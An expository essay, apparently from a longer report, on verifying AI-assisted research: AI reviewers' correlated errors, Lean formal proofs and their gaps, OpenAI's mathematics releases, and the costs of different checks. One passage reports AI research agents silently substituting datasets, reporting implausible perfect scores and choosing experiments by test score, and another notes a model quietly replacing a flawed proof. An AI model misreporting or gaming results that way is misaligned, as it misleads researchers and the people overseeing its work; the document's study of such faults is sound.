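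A consistent reviewer isn't necessarily a good one. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and three of them gave at least 96% of the papers a "weak accept" or better. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. A model that rates nearly every paper favorably will be consistent, but its ratings won't help an editor. A model can also be consistent because it fails nearly everything. When models graded AI agents' work on open research problems for *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. On some of the later criteria, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent, partly because it failed every submission.

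Models seem to be better at ranking papers than at scoring them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that ratings by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers no better than a coin toss (AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51). Their percentile rankings did better, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. On 99 submissions to ICLR 2027, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. With so small a sample, that gap could be due to chance. Human reviewers also miss a lot, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a model is right.

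Authors can also exploit unstable scores. Jessica Hullman argues that the noisier reviewing becomes, the more authors gain by submitting sloppy work and hoping for luck. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with the paper. Reviews cost about six cents each on average in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, so an author could generate fifty and submit the most favorable one. King and Worthington's plan partly guards against this, because the editor would also see a second AI review from a prompt that the journal keeps private.

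### When the writer and the reviewer share a model

An author may use Claude to write and check a paper, then submit it to a journal where a reviewer also uses Claude. Both checks could miss the same error, since models are more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is their own. Planted errors don't test for this, because they don't come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing model might share. The second explanation for MathArena's falling error rate raises a similar concern.

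Adding AI reviewers from different companies helps less than adding human reviewers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 machine-learning submissions. One model's scores agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as strongly correlated as people's. The pooled reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Mueller tried six remedies, such as choosing more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none restored independent judgement while also improving the scores.

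The arithmetic of averages explains why extra reviewers add so little. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, eight reviewers are worth 2.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 3.3.

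Litvak's results look more encouraging, since all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors and the best one alone caught 71. But catching errors is a different task from scoring. A panel catches an error if just one member mentions it, while its score is an average, so a mistake that most members share will affect the result. Pooling also produces more to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates.

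Human reviewers may also be becoming less independent. Voss cites an estimate that AI generated about 21% of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026. According to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), reviews that a detector flags as AI-written share more of their criticisms than other reviews of the same paper do. A third ICLR review added an average of 6.12 new criticisms in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, although the average review made slightly more criticisms in 2027. AI use may not be the whole cause. Two reviews in the same AI style may be easier to match, and the detector may tend to flag people who raise common criticisms.

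### AI reviews at AAAI and TMLR

The largest trial so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one AI review. The conference clearly labelled these reviews, kept at least two human reviewers on every paper and didn't let the AI give scores or recommendations. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the web, and it checked its draft review for flaws before finishing. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day for under a dollar each.

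Biswas and colleagues, who ran the trial, received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor points. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

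Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. These figures are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and they don't show whether the errors were real.

The planted-error test showed that the system detected some errors but left them out of its finished reviews, which the survey couldn't show. The stage that examined significance found 53% of the errors planted in that category, but the finished reviews mentioned only 45%.

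In July 2026, TMLR began a narrower experiment in which every submission receives one AI review alongside the usual human ones. The AI assesses only whether the work is sound, which suits TMLR's acceptance criteria. That leaves people to judge novelty and importance, which AAAI's respondents thought its AI judged badly. But an AI reviewer can check only the material it is given, so it would miss the leak in the image-classifier paper unless it also had the image files.

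## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what must a person still read?

An AI reviewer that finds no fault with a proof is giving an opinion, which may be wrong. Mathematicians can get much stronger evidence by writing the proof in a formal language and having a program check every step. Several of the biggest AI results of 2026 came with formal proofs. But the program checks only the formal proof, and most people read a paper in English, so somebody still has to compare the two.

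### How a proof checker works

Most of these proofs use Lean, a free programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. An author first defines the objects the theorem is about, usually by building on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics. The author next writes the formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean. The author or an AI model then writes the proof, which can include commands that make Lean search for routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete record of elementary steps.

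A small program called the kernel checks that record. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as inferring B from "A" and "A implies B", so an invented step fails however plausible it looks. Readers therefore have to trust only the kernel, not the model that wrote the proof. In case the standard kernel has a bug, programmers have written independent ones. Lean's website lists a public benchmark, the Lean Kernel Arena, that compares them.

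A reader can also ask Lean to list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. If an author skips a step by typing "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean gives a warning and adds an extra axiom to the list. The list would also show if an author had simply assumed the theorem. A tool called comparator automatically checks that a submission proves exactly the same statement as a trusted formal copy, using only permitted axioms. Lean's formalization leaderboard uses comparator to verify solutions.

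If a proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Other questions about the paper need a person:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does each step of the formal proof follow? | The kernel |
| Does the proof have gaps or hidden assumptions? | The list of axioms |
| Does the formal statement mean what the paper claims? | A person who understands both |
| Is the proof in the paper correct? | A referee, or a comparison with the formal proof |
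| Does the theorem answer the question people care about? | Specialists |

### A true theorem with a false title

Suppose the theorist behind the image-classifier paper wants to show that the classifier makes only a limited number of mistakes, however many photographs it labels. Let *mistakes n* be the number of mistakes in the first *n* photographs. The theorist writes this in Lean:

```lean
def BoundedMistakes (mistakes : Nat → Nat) : Prop :=
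  ∀ n, ∃ C, mistakes n ≤ C

theorem few_mistakes (mistakes : Nat → Nat) :
    BoundedMistakes mistakes :=
  fun n => ⟨mistakes n, Nat.le_refl _⟩
```

The second line means "for every *n* there is a number *C* such that *mistakes n* is at most *C*". Lean accepts the proof, which takes *C* to be *mistakes n* itself. That choice always works, so the theorem is true even of a classifier that gets every photograph wrong. The theorist should have written `∃ C, ∀ n, mistakes n ≤ C`, which requires a single *C* that works for every *n*. This can't be proved for all classifiers, because one that is always wrong makes *n* mistakes in *n* photographs, which eventually exceeds any fixed *C*.

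The theorist could now publish "Our classifier makes a bounded number of mistakes (verified in Lean)". Lean did verify the theorem, but the title may be false. A reader can catch this by reading the definition, without reading the proof. That is easy here, but a research theorem's statement can depend on dozens of definitions, and a reader has to trace each one back to something standard.

Real papers can have a similar gap between topic and theorem. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) proposes a way to attack an open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and comes with a library of Lean-verified theorems. The paper states that the library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations enter only through assumptions. Lean has confirmed that the conclusions follow from those assumptions,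 but not that any fluid satisfies the assumptions. A reader who saw only the words "Lean-verified" could easily think Lean had confirmed both.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

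Two months before its October release, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In the October release, Lean had checked the main results of only 300 of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the first withdrawals, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge. For the other 419, readers had only the written argument. OpenAI warned in its notes to the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

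On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties.

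A wrong sign can do this much damage because constructions often depend on two terms cancelling. The terms *a* and −*a* add up to zero, but if the second should have been +*a*, the sum is really 2*a* and the object lacks the property it was built to have. Another paper can then use the object without making any new mistake, so a referee who checked only that paper, and reasonably took the cited construction as given, would find nothing wrong.

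A Lean theorem that uses an earlier result must include a proof of that result, or the missing part appears in the list of axioms. This matters a lot in a release where manuscripts build on one another. The 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions) depends on two other manuscripts from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

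By 10 October, 14 more manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at the frontier. Including the withdrawals, 17 of 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had problems within four days. This is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because few people could have read many of the manuscripts by then. An AI search for counterexamples had found major errors in about 6% of earlier arXiv papers. The formalized results should have a lower error rate than that, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of the others.

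Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told The Verge that readers can study work that may be wrong, wait for someone else to study it, or wait for a formal proof. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to improve the exposition and citations in future releases.

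Even the formalized results needed further reading before use. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Several mathematicians told The Verge that the Lean code didn't always match the papers. On the blog that carries *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit asked whether anyone could trust the Lean verification of hundreds of results when there were doubts about the Navier–Stokes one.

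Some statements are quick to check, so that suspicion seems too broad. One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating in it, and someone outside OpenAI has re-run the check. The four other manuscripts in the release that cite this result have a much firmer basis than the two that relied on the wrong sign.

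### The Navier–Stokes proof in two versions

The doubts about Navier–Stokes go back to 8 September, when OpenAI announced that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed at some point after a finite time. Whether this can happen was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents found a proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify a Lean version, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

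The theorem is proved, but a month later Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. They accept that the theorem is correct and take no position on whether the written proof is. They argue that checking the Lean proof gives no evidence that the written one is correct.

They explain the problem with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1, which is true. They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorization

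*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At *x* = 0 this factorization gives −1, while *p*(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). An author who submitted the false proof along with the Lean file could truthfully report that Lean had verified the theorem, and the paper would still contain the false proof.

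A formal proof can easily differ from the paper's written proof whenever a system keeps revising it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the formal proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the paper's argument. If a written step is wrong or hard to formalize, the system can still succeed by proving the theorem another way.

Bastounis and colleagues examine two places where the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differ. One is Lemma 8.6, about a function *F* that repeats in two directions. The lemma bounds the derivatives, up to order *m*, of the solution to an equation involving *F*. The written version needs a bound on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs one up to order *m* + 5.

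The extra derivative comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by roughly |*k*|*ᵐ*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*⁺⁴. Each wave therefore contributes at most a constant times

(1 + |*k*|) · |*k*|*ᵐ* / (1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*⁺⁴ ≤ 1/(1 + |*k*|)³,

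and in two dimensions these contributions have a finite sum. The Lean proof uses a ready-made estimate with a fourth power in place of the third, so it needs one more derivative. The written argument for this lemma works, provided that the earlier bound it uses for the first factor is right. Lean's weaker version does no harm, because *F* has derivatives of every order.

The other, larger difference is in how the proofs show that two solutions must be the same. Both bound an integral involving the difference between the solutions' pressures. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The written proof cites a published theorem that the Lean proof doesn't need. Neither bound can simply replace the other, so Lean hasn't checked the written one.

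When Bastounis and colleagues named each passage and said they were concerned about it, GPT-6 Astra found each of the two discrepancies in just over three minutes. It gave page and line numbers that the team could verify, which matters because models tend to agree with a worried user. Comparing a paper with its formal proof may be a good job for AI, as long as someone checks the differences it reports. The team also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but that worst-case result doesn't rule out a faithful translation of this particular paper.

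News coverage partly misunderstood the finding. Reed (2026), writing for the news site El-Balad.com, reports an error in the Lean version and concludes that people must check that version before treating the result as settled. But a weaker lemma isn't an error if the rest of the proof needs nothing stronger, and the kernel would have rejected the proof if it needed more. The written proof, rather than the Lean version, still needs a referee. Reed quotes Hansen as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and includes no reply from OpenAI. The company describes its code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate for the main theorem, but a reader could easily take it to cover every lemma.

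A formal proof can also come before any readable one. In August Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Lean confirmed the proof, but Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, according to Scientific American. The two then began working through the proof step by step to write a version that other researchers could follow. They already knew the theorem was true, so their aim was to understand why.

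### Did OpenAI solve the problem people meant?

The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, lists four statements. A proof of any one of them settles the prize question.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | External force | What a proof must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | none | A smooth flow always stays smooth | open |
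| B | A repeating box | none | The same | open |
| C | All of space | allowed | Some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown | proved |
| D | A repeating box | allowed | The same | proved |

OpenAI proved statements C and D of the Clay problem, which allow an outside force on the fluid. Most specialists had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force, where any blowup would have to come from the fluid's own motion. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago agrees that the Clay problem is settled, but told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that "the most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, whose earlier work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa laid out the method, defends including a force because every known fluid is subject to one.

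But the force in this proof, unlike gravity, follows a formula contrived to make the fluid blow up. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup disappears without the force, so the method can't be extended to statements A and B. Silvestre takes this to mean that the version with a force wasn't the problem mathematicians wanted to solve.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. OpenAI solved the problem as the institute had posed it, and the case without a force remains open. No proof checker could have settled this disagreement, because a formal statement could match option C word for word and option C could still differ from what most specialists had in mind. Hsu's physics paper had a similar weakness, but there specialists disputed whether the paper's test supported its conclusion. Nobody doubts that option C was on the institute's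 list.

To confirm that OpenAI proved option C, a reader has to check that the formal statement requires the starting flow and the force to be smooth and to fade quickly at large distances, and that it excludes every smooth solution with bounded energy. If it allowed a jagged force, the theorem could be a true result about blowup without being option C. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that the code was public, but that by 20 September nobody outside OpenAI seemed to have announced an audit of its axioms and statements. Bastounis and colleagues studied parts of the code closely, looking for mismatches, and raised none in the main theorem.

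### A long proof and a short statement

Theorems about the zeta function are much easier to compare with their formal versions. OpenAI's 199-page manuscript rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that, apart from some well-known exceptions, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathlib contains this formal statement of the hypothesis:

```lean
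def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

It means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, other than the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, and the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point.

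A careful reader would also check that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function, since the toy theorem failed because of a bad definition. Mathlib's definition is technical, but the library includes proofs of two key properties. The function equals the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. A reader can check any formal definition this way, without studying its construction, by looking for proved theorems that a wrong definition would contradict.

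The length of a proof doesn't change how much a person must read to know what was proved. To find out what OpenAI proved about the zeta function, a reader has to understand the short formal statement and the definitions behind it, and needs the 199 pages only to learn why the theorem is true. The same would hold if a formal proof ran to ten million lines.

### What Lean cannot check

Most papers make claims about the world, which no proof checker can verify. Lean could verify the theorem in the image-classifier paper, but it couldn't detect that some test images had slipped into the training set, because the photographs aren't part of the proof. A formal proof can assume that the two sets don't overlap. That assumption then appears in the theorem's statement, where a reader can question it, but someone would still have to compare the image files to find out whether it's true.

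Lean also would not check whether the theorem and the experiments used the same meaning of "stable". People must also choose what to calculate. Even if Lean had verified every line of algebra behind Hsu's criterion, Oppenheim could still have objected that the criterion tested for nonlocality instead of nonlinearity. Diósi's proof that averages of a certain kind preserve microcausality would be easier to formalize, but physicists would still have to decide which theories it covers.

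Woit describes a recent case in which Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to extend a method for defining certain particle theories on a grid of points. As far as Woit knows, Craig had never written about such grids before. Craig and colleagues proposed tests of the method, including verification in Lean, and Astra carried them out. This is a sensible way to check mathematics outside one's own field. But Woit's main objection is that physicists had largely abandoned the approach as unpromising, and a valid proof can't refute that judgement about physics.

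Clinical trials and surveys depend even more on things outside the mathematics. Lean can verify that a formula for combining trial results is correct, and a program can apply it without a mistake, but the combined result would still be wrong if one of the trials reported invented measurements.

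## Which checks catch which errors, and what do they cost?

Claims that a proof checker can't verify need other checks. These range from looking up a reference, which anyone can do in a minute, to repeating an experiment, which can take a laboratory months. Each misses some kinds of error completely, so an author or editor has to choose checks to suit the claim.

### Matching checks to errors

The times below are rough estimates for a paper with about 40 references and one main result.

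| Check | Can find | Can't find | Who can do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve every reference | Invented works, wrong details | Real papers that don't support the claim | Anyone | Under an hour |
| Open the references that carry the argument | Misused citations | Errors in the cited papers | Someone who can read papers in that field | 15 minutes each |
| Test the numbers for consistency | Impossible averages, tables that disagree | Invented data that add up | Anyone with a calculator | 1–2 hours |
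| Get an AI review | Contradictions, gaps, some wrong steps | Missing information, errors the model shares with the author | Anyone, though judging the comments takes expertise | Minutes, plus an hour or two of sorting |
| Try limiting cases and known cases | Wrong formulas, tests that measure the wrong thing | Errors that vanish in those cases | A specialist | Minutes to hours |
| Ask the authors to explain the work | Authors who can't vouch for it | Mistakes the authors sincerely believe | An editor | About 3 hours |
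| Re-run the code | Numbers the code doesn't produce | Code that does the wrong thing | A programmer with the data | Hours to days |
| Inspect the code and logs | Leaked test data, unreported experiments | Faults hidden by edited logs | A programmer, or an AI model with instructions | Hours to days |
| Redo the analysis from raw data | Coding mistakes, results that depend on one choice | False data | A statistician or similar | Days to weeks |
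| Re-derive the central result | Wrong steps, hidden assumptions | A correct answer to the wrong question | A specialist | Days to months |
| Write a formal proof | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the paper's claim | An expert or an AI model, plus a reader for the statement | Hours to months |
| Repeat the experiment | Results that don't hold up | The reason they don't | Another laboratory | Months |

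It usually makes sense to start with the quickest checks, but the errors they catch are rarely the most important. Suppose that looking up a paper's references takes an hour and finds a problem in 3% of papers, while re-running its code takes ten hours and finds one in 15%. In 100 hours, an editor could find three papers with false references, or one or two with false results. The false results matter more, because a paper's findings can still hold after a false reference is removed.

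### Looking up references and reading them

To check a reference, a reader finds the cited work in a database and compares the title, authors and year with the citation. Software can do a first pass in minutes, but someone still has to look up each reference it flags, because many flags are false alarms.

The next step is to open the references that the conclusion depends on, which are those whose cited claims would undermine it if they were false. There are usually only a handful. In the image-classifier paper, the whole case for a new method may depend on a source cited for the claim that earlier methods fail on small datasets, but not on one cited for the remark that hospitals use classifiers. The reader should look for the specific result in the body of each source, because an abstract may leave out the conditions under which it held.

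This step would have exposed Turner's fake genomics paper, whose references were all real but irrelevant.

### Averages that can't exist

Some reported numbers are impossible, and a reader can show this without seeing the data. In 2016 Nick Brown and James Heathers described a simple test for averages called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). Suppose 20 people rate a film from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and a paper reports a mean rating of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and dividing that by 20 always gives a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the mean can't be 3.48.

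The reader should then look for an innocent explanation. Skipped answers wouldn't explain the mean, because no number of raters below 20 gives 3.48 either. With 21 raters, a total of 73 would give 3.476, which rounds to 3.48, so the paper may have misreported the sample size. The film's raters could also have used half marks, since 69.5 divided by 20 is 3.475, which also rounds to 3.48. GRIM shows that something in the report is wrong or missing, but it can't identify what it is.

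The test weakens as samples grow. With *n* raters and means reported to two decimal places, only about *n* in every 100 values are possible, so an invented mean has roughly a 20% chance of passing when *n* is 20 and a 90% chance when *n* is 90. With 100 or more raters, every mean passes. A table of several means is harder to fake. Five independently invented means would all pass about 0.03% of the time with 20 raters (0.2⁵), but 59% of the time with 90.

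Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology papers, and about half had at least one impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine papers and confirmed a reporting error in every one.

A reader can also recompute a p-value from the test statistic beside it. For example, *t* = 2.10 with 38 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about .04, so a reported value of .004 probably has an extra zero. Percentages should correspond to whole numbers of people, and the same quantity should have the same value in every table. The Hong Kong fertility paper fails this last check because it gives two different values for the 1996 birth rate.

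These checks catch numbers that a person mistyped or a model made up while writing a sentence, but they miss means that a model calculated from a wholly invented dataset, because the arithmetic will be correct.

### Running the analysis again

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides checking a computed result into three jobs: checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. Re-running the code does the second job. It catches a number that somebody typed in by hand or that came from an older version of the program, but not a mistake in the code, which produces the same wrong number every time.

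A re-run rarely matches the reported result exactly when a program uses random numbers, as most machine-learning code does. If the image-classifier paper reports 92.3% and five new runs give between 91.7% and 92.6%, the number is fine. If they give between 88% and 90%, the authors may have reported their luckiest run.

To check the code as well, a second person can rewrite the analysis from the raw data, following the paper's description without using the original program. If the results disagree, either someone has made a mistake or the paper has left out a choice that affects the answer.

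Tests written in advance are quicker, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor flagged scientific code that had passed its tests. A sample of 20 flags included cases where the code departed from its instructions, the instructions contradicted themselves, or the tests were too weak. The study didn't establish which flags pointed to real defects.

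Some data faults have their own tests that take little work. Besides comparing the image files, the programmer can check for leaked test photographs by giving a random 20% of the photographs a wrong label before the program divides them into training and test sets. If none have leaked, the classifier should score no more than about 80% on the test set, because it can't predict which labels are wrong. If the same photographs end up in both sets, it can memorize their wrong labels and score higher.

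### What code and logs reveal

A reviewer needs the research artifacts (the data, code, logs and intermediate files behind a paper) to do most of this. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) measured how much these artifacts help. It studied two open-source systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task invented so that neither could have seen it in training.

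Neither system was clearly caught training on the test data, but both sometimes replaced the dataset with a smaller or artificial one without saying so in the paper. In some runs, the team secretly made 20% of the test labels wrong, which capped an honest score at about 80%. According to an earlier preprint of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of those runs.

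Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported. The team took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment 49% of the time, compared with never before the swap.

Luo and colleagues used a language model as the auditor. They gave it written rules for recognizing each fault and asked whether a project contained that fault. Half of the projects were faulty, some because the team had planted the fault. The model was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

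The preprint has slightly lower figures and names the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reports that access to the artifacts raised accuracy from 45.5% to 80% at detecting leaked test data, and from 53.5% to 70% at detecting when only the best of several results was reported. Even with access to all the material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects and caught 78% of the faulty ones. If only 10% of projects were faulty, fewer than one in four flagged projects would actually be faulty.

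The study therefore gives good evidence that these faults are hard to see in a manuscript, but weaker evidence that an AI auditor is ready to catch them. The model is also old, and nobody has run the same test with human reviewers. Luo and colleagues describe their auditor as a set of rules for known faults and don't expect it to find new ones.

They recommend that journals require complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. This would help more against carelessness than against fraud, because a dishonest author could edit the code and logs to hide faults, much as the team edited a project's code and logs to create some of the faulty examples. Logs can also be enormous, and companies may refuse to release them.

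### Deriving a result again

A second person can check a derivation thoroughly by starting from the same assumptions and working out the answer without looking at the paper's steps. This is much slower than reading the derivation, but a reader tends to accept its unstated assumptions. Few people have time to re-derive a whole paper, so it makes sense to re-derive the result that everything else depends on, such as the central formula in Schwartz's collider calculation.

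Before doing that, it's worth trying the result on cases where the answer is obvious. Take the earlier formula for how many independent reviewers a panel of *n* is worth, where ρ is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Suppose an AI model had written *n* / (1 + *n*ρ) instead. A reader can find the mistake in under a minute by trying *n* = 1. A panel of one should be worth exactly one reviewer, but with ρ = 0.3 this formula gives 0.77.

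Suppose the model had written *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ²). This correctly gives 1 for one reviewer, *n* for uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) and 1 for identical errors (ρ = 1). But for eight reviewers and ρ = 0.3, it gives 4.9 instead of 2.6. To catch this, someone would have to derive the formula or simulate a panel with partly correlated errors. Checking limiting cases therefore catches only some wrong formulas. A new test such as Hsu's also needs to be checked on known cases, some that should pass and some that should fail.

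### A record of who checked what

Readers usually can't tell which of these checks anyone has done. Authors could tell them with a short table that lists each main claim, who checked it, that person's field, the method, and what result would have shown the claim to be false. This proposal would be most useful for papers that cross fields.

In an invented example, an atmospheric scientist (Okafor), an economist (Lindqvist) and a software engineer (Rao) use satellite images and a neural network to estimate air pollution near schools. They conclude that pollution on exam days lowers pupils' marks. Their pollution estimates are in micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air.

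| Main claim | Who checked it | Field | Method | What would have shown it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's pollution estimates are off by no more than 3 micrograms on average | Rao | Software engineering | Compared them with 40 ground monitors not used in training | An average error above 3 |
| Outdoor particles reach classrooms | Okafor | Atmospheric science | Read the five studies cited | Measurements showing no indoor rise on polluted days |
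| Marks fall by 0.8 points for every 10 micrograms | Lindqvist | Economics | Rewrote the analysis from raw exam records | A different estimate, or an equally large "effect" from pollution a month after the exam |
| The correction for errors in the pollution estimates is valid (an AI model derived it) | Lindqvist, in part | Economics; no author is a statistician | Tried it on 1,000 simulated datasets with a known effect | An average result that missed the known effect |
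| Cutting pollution by a quarter would raise the national pass rate by two points | Nobody | None | None | Not stated |

The last two rows are the most useful, and "All authors reviewed the manuscript" would have hidden both. An editor who reads the fourth row knows to find a statistician, because a correction can work in simulations and fail on real data that break its assumptions. After reading the fifth, the authors know to test the claim, soften it or remove it, and a journalist knows not to put it in a headline.

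If the authors have done the checks, filling in the record takes perhaps an hour. They could lie, but an editor can ask for evidence of a specific statement such as "Rao compared the estimates with 40 monitors."

Some venues already use parts of this idea. TMLR reviewers compare claims with evidence, and authors can fix a mismatch by narrowing the claim. NeurIPS requires authors to answer a 15-question checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and to justify each answer. One question is whether every theoretical result has a full set of assumptions and a complete and correct proof, but the answer doesn't have to include who checked the proof or how.

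The NeurIPS checklist also shows how such a form can fail. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 examined authors' checklist answers for 234 papers. Over 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found this useful. But when the team had an AI model rewrite the justifications, inventing details where necessary, GPT-4 became noticeably more lenient. A checking record would have the same weakness if only software read it, so a person would sometimes have to ask for the evidence.

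### Who pays for the checking?

Volunteers still do most of the work of checking papers. Shah's interviews with authors took about three hours per paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027. At three hours each, interviews for all of them would take 100 people a full year. ACL Rolling Review dealt with its surge in May by making authors do more reviewing, which spreads the work more fairly but doesn't reduce it.

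**Submission limits** reduce the reviewing load and take a venue little effort. STOC allows each author five submissions for 2027. AISTATS, a statistics and machine-learning conference, allows 12, or three for authors who have never had a paper accepted at any of four major conferences. JPART, a public administration journal, allows three a year, and an author whose first two are desk-rejected can't submit a third.

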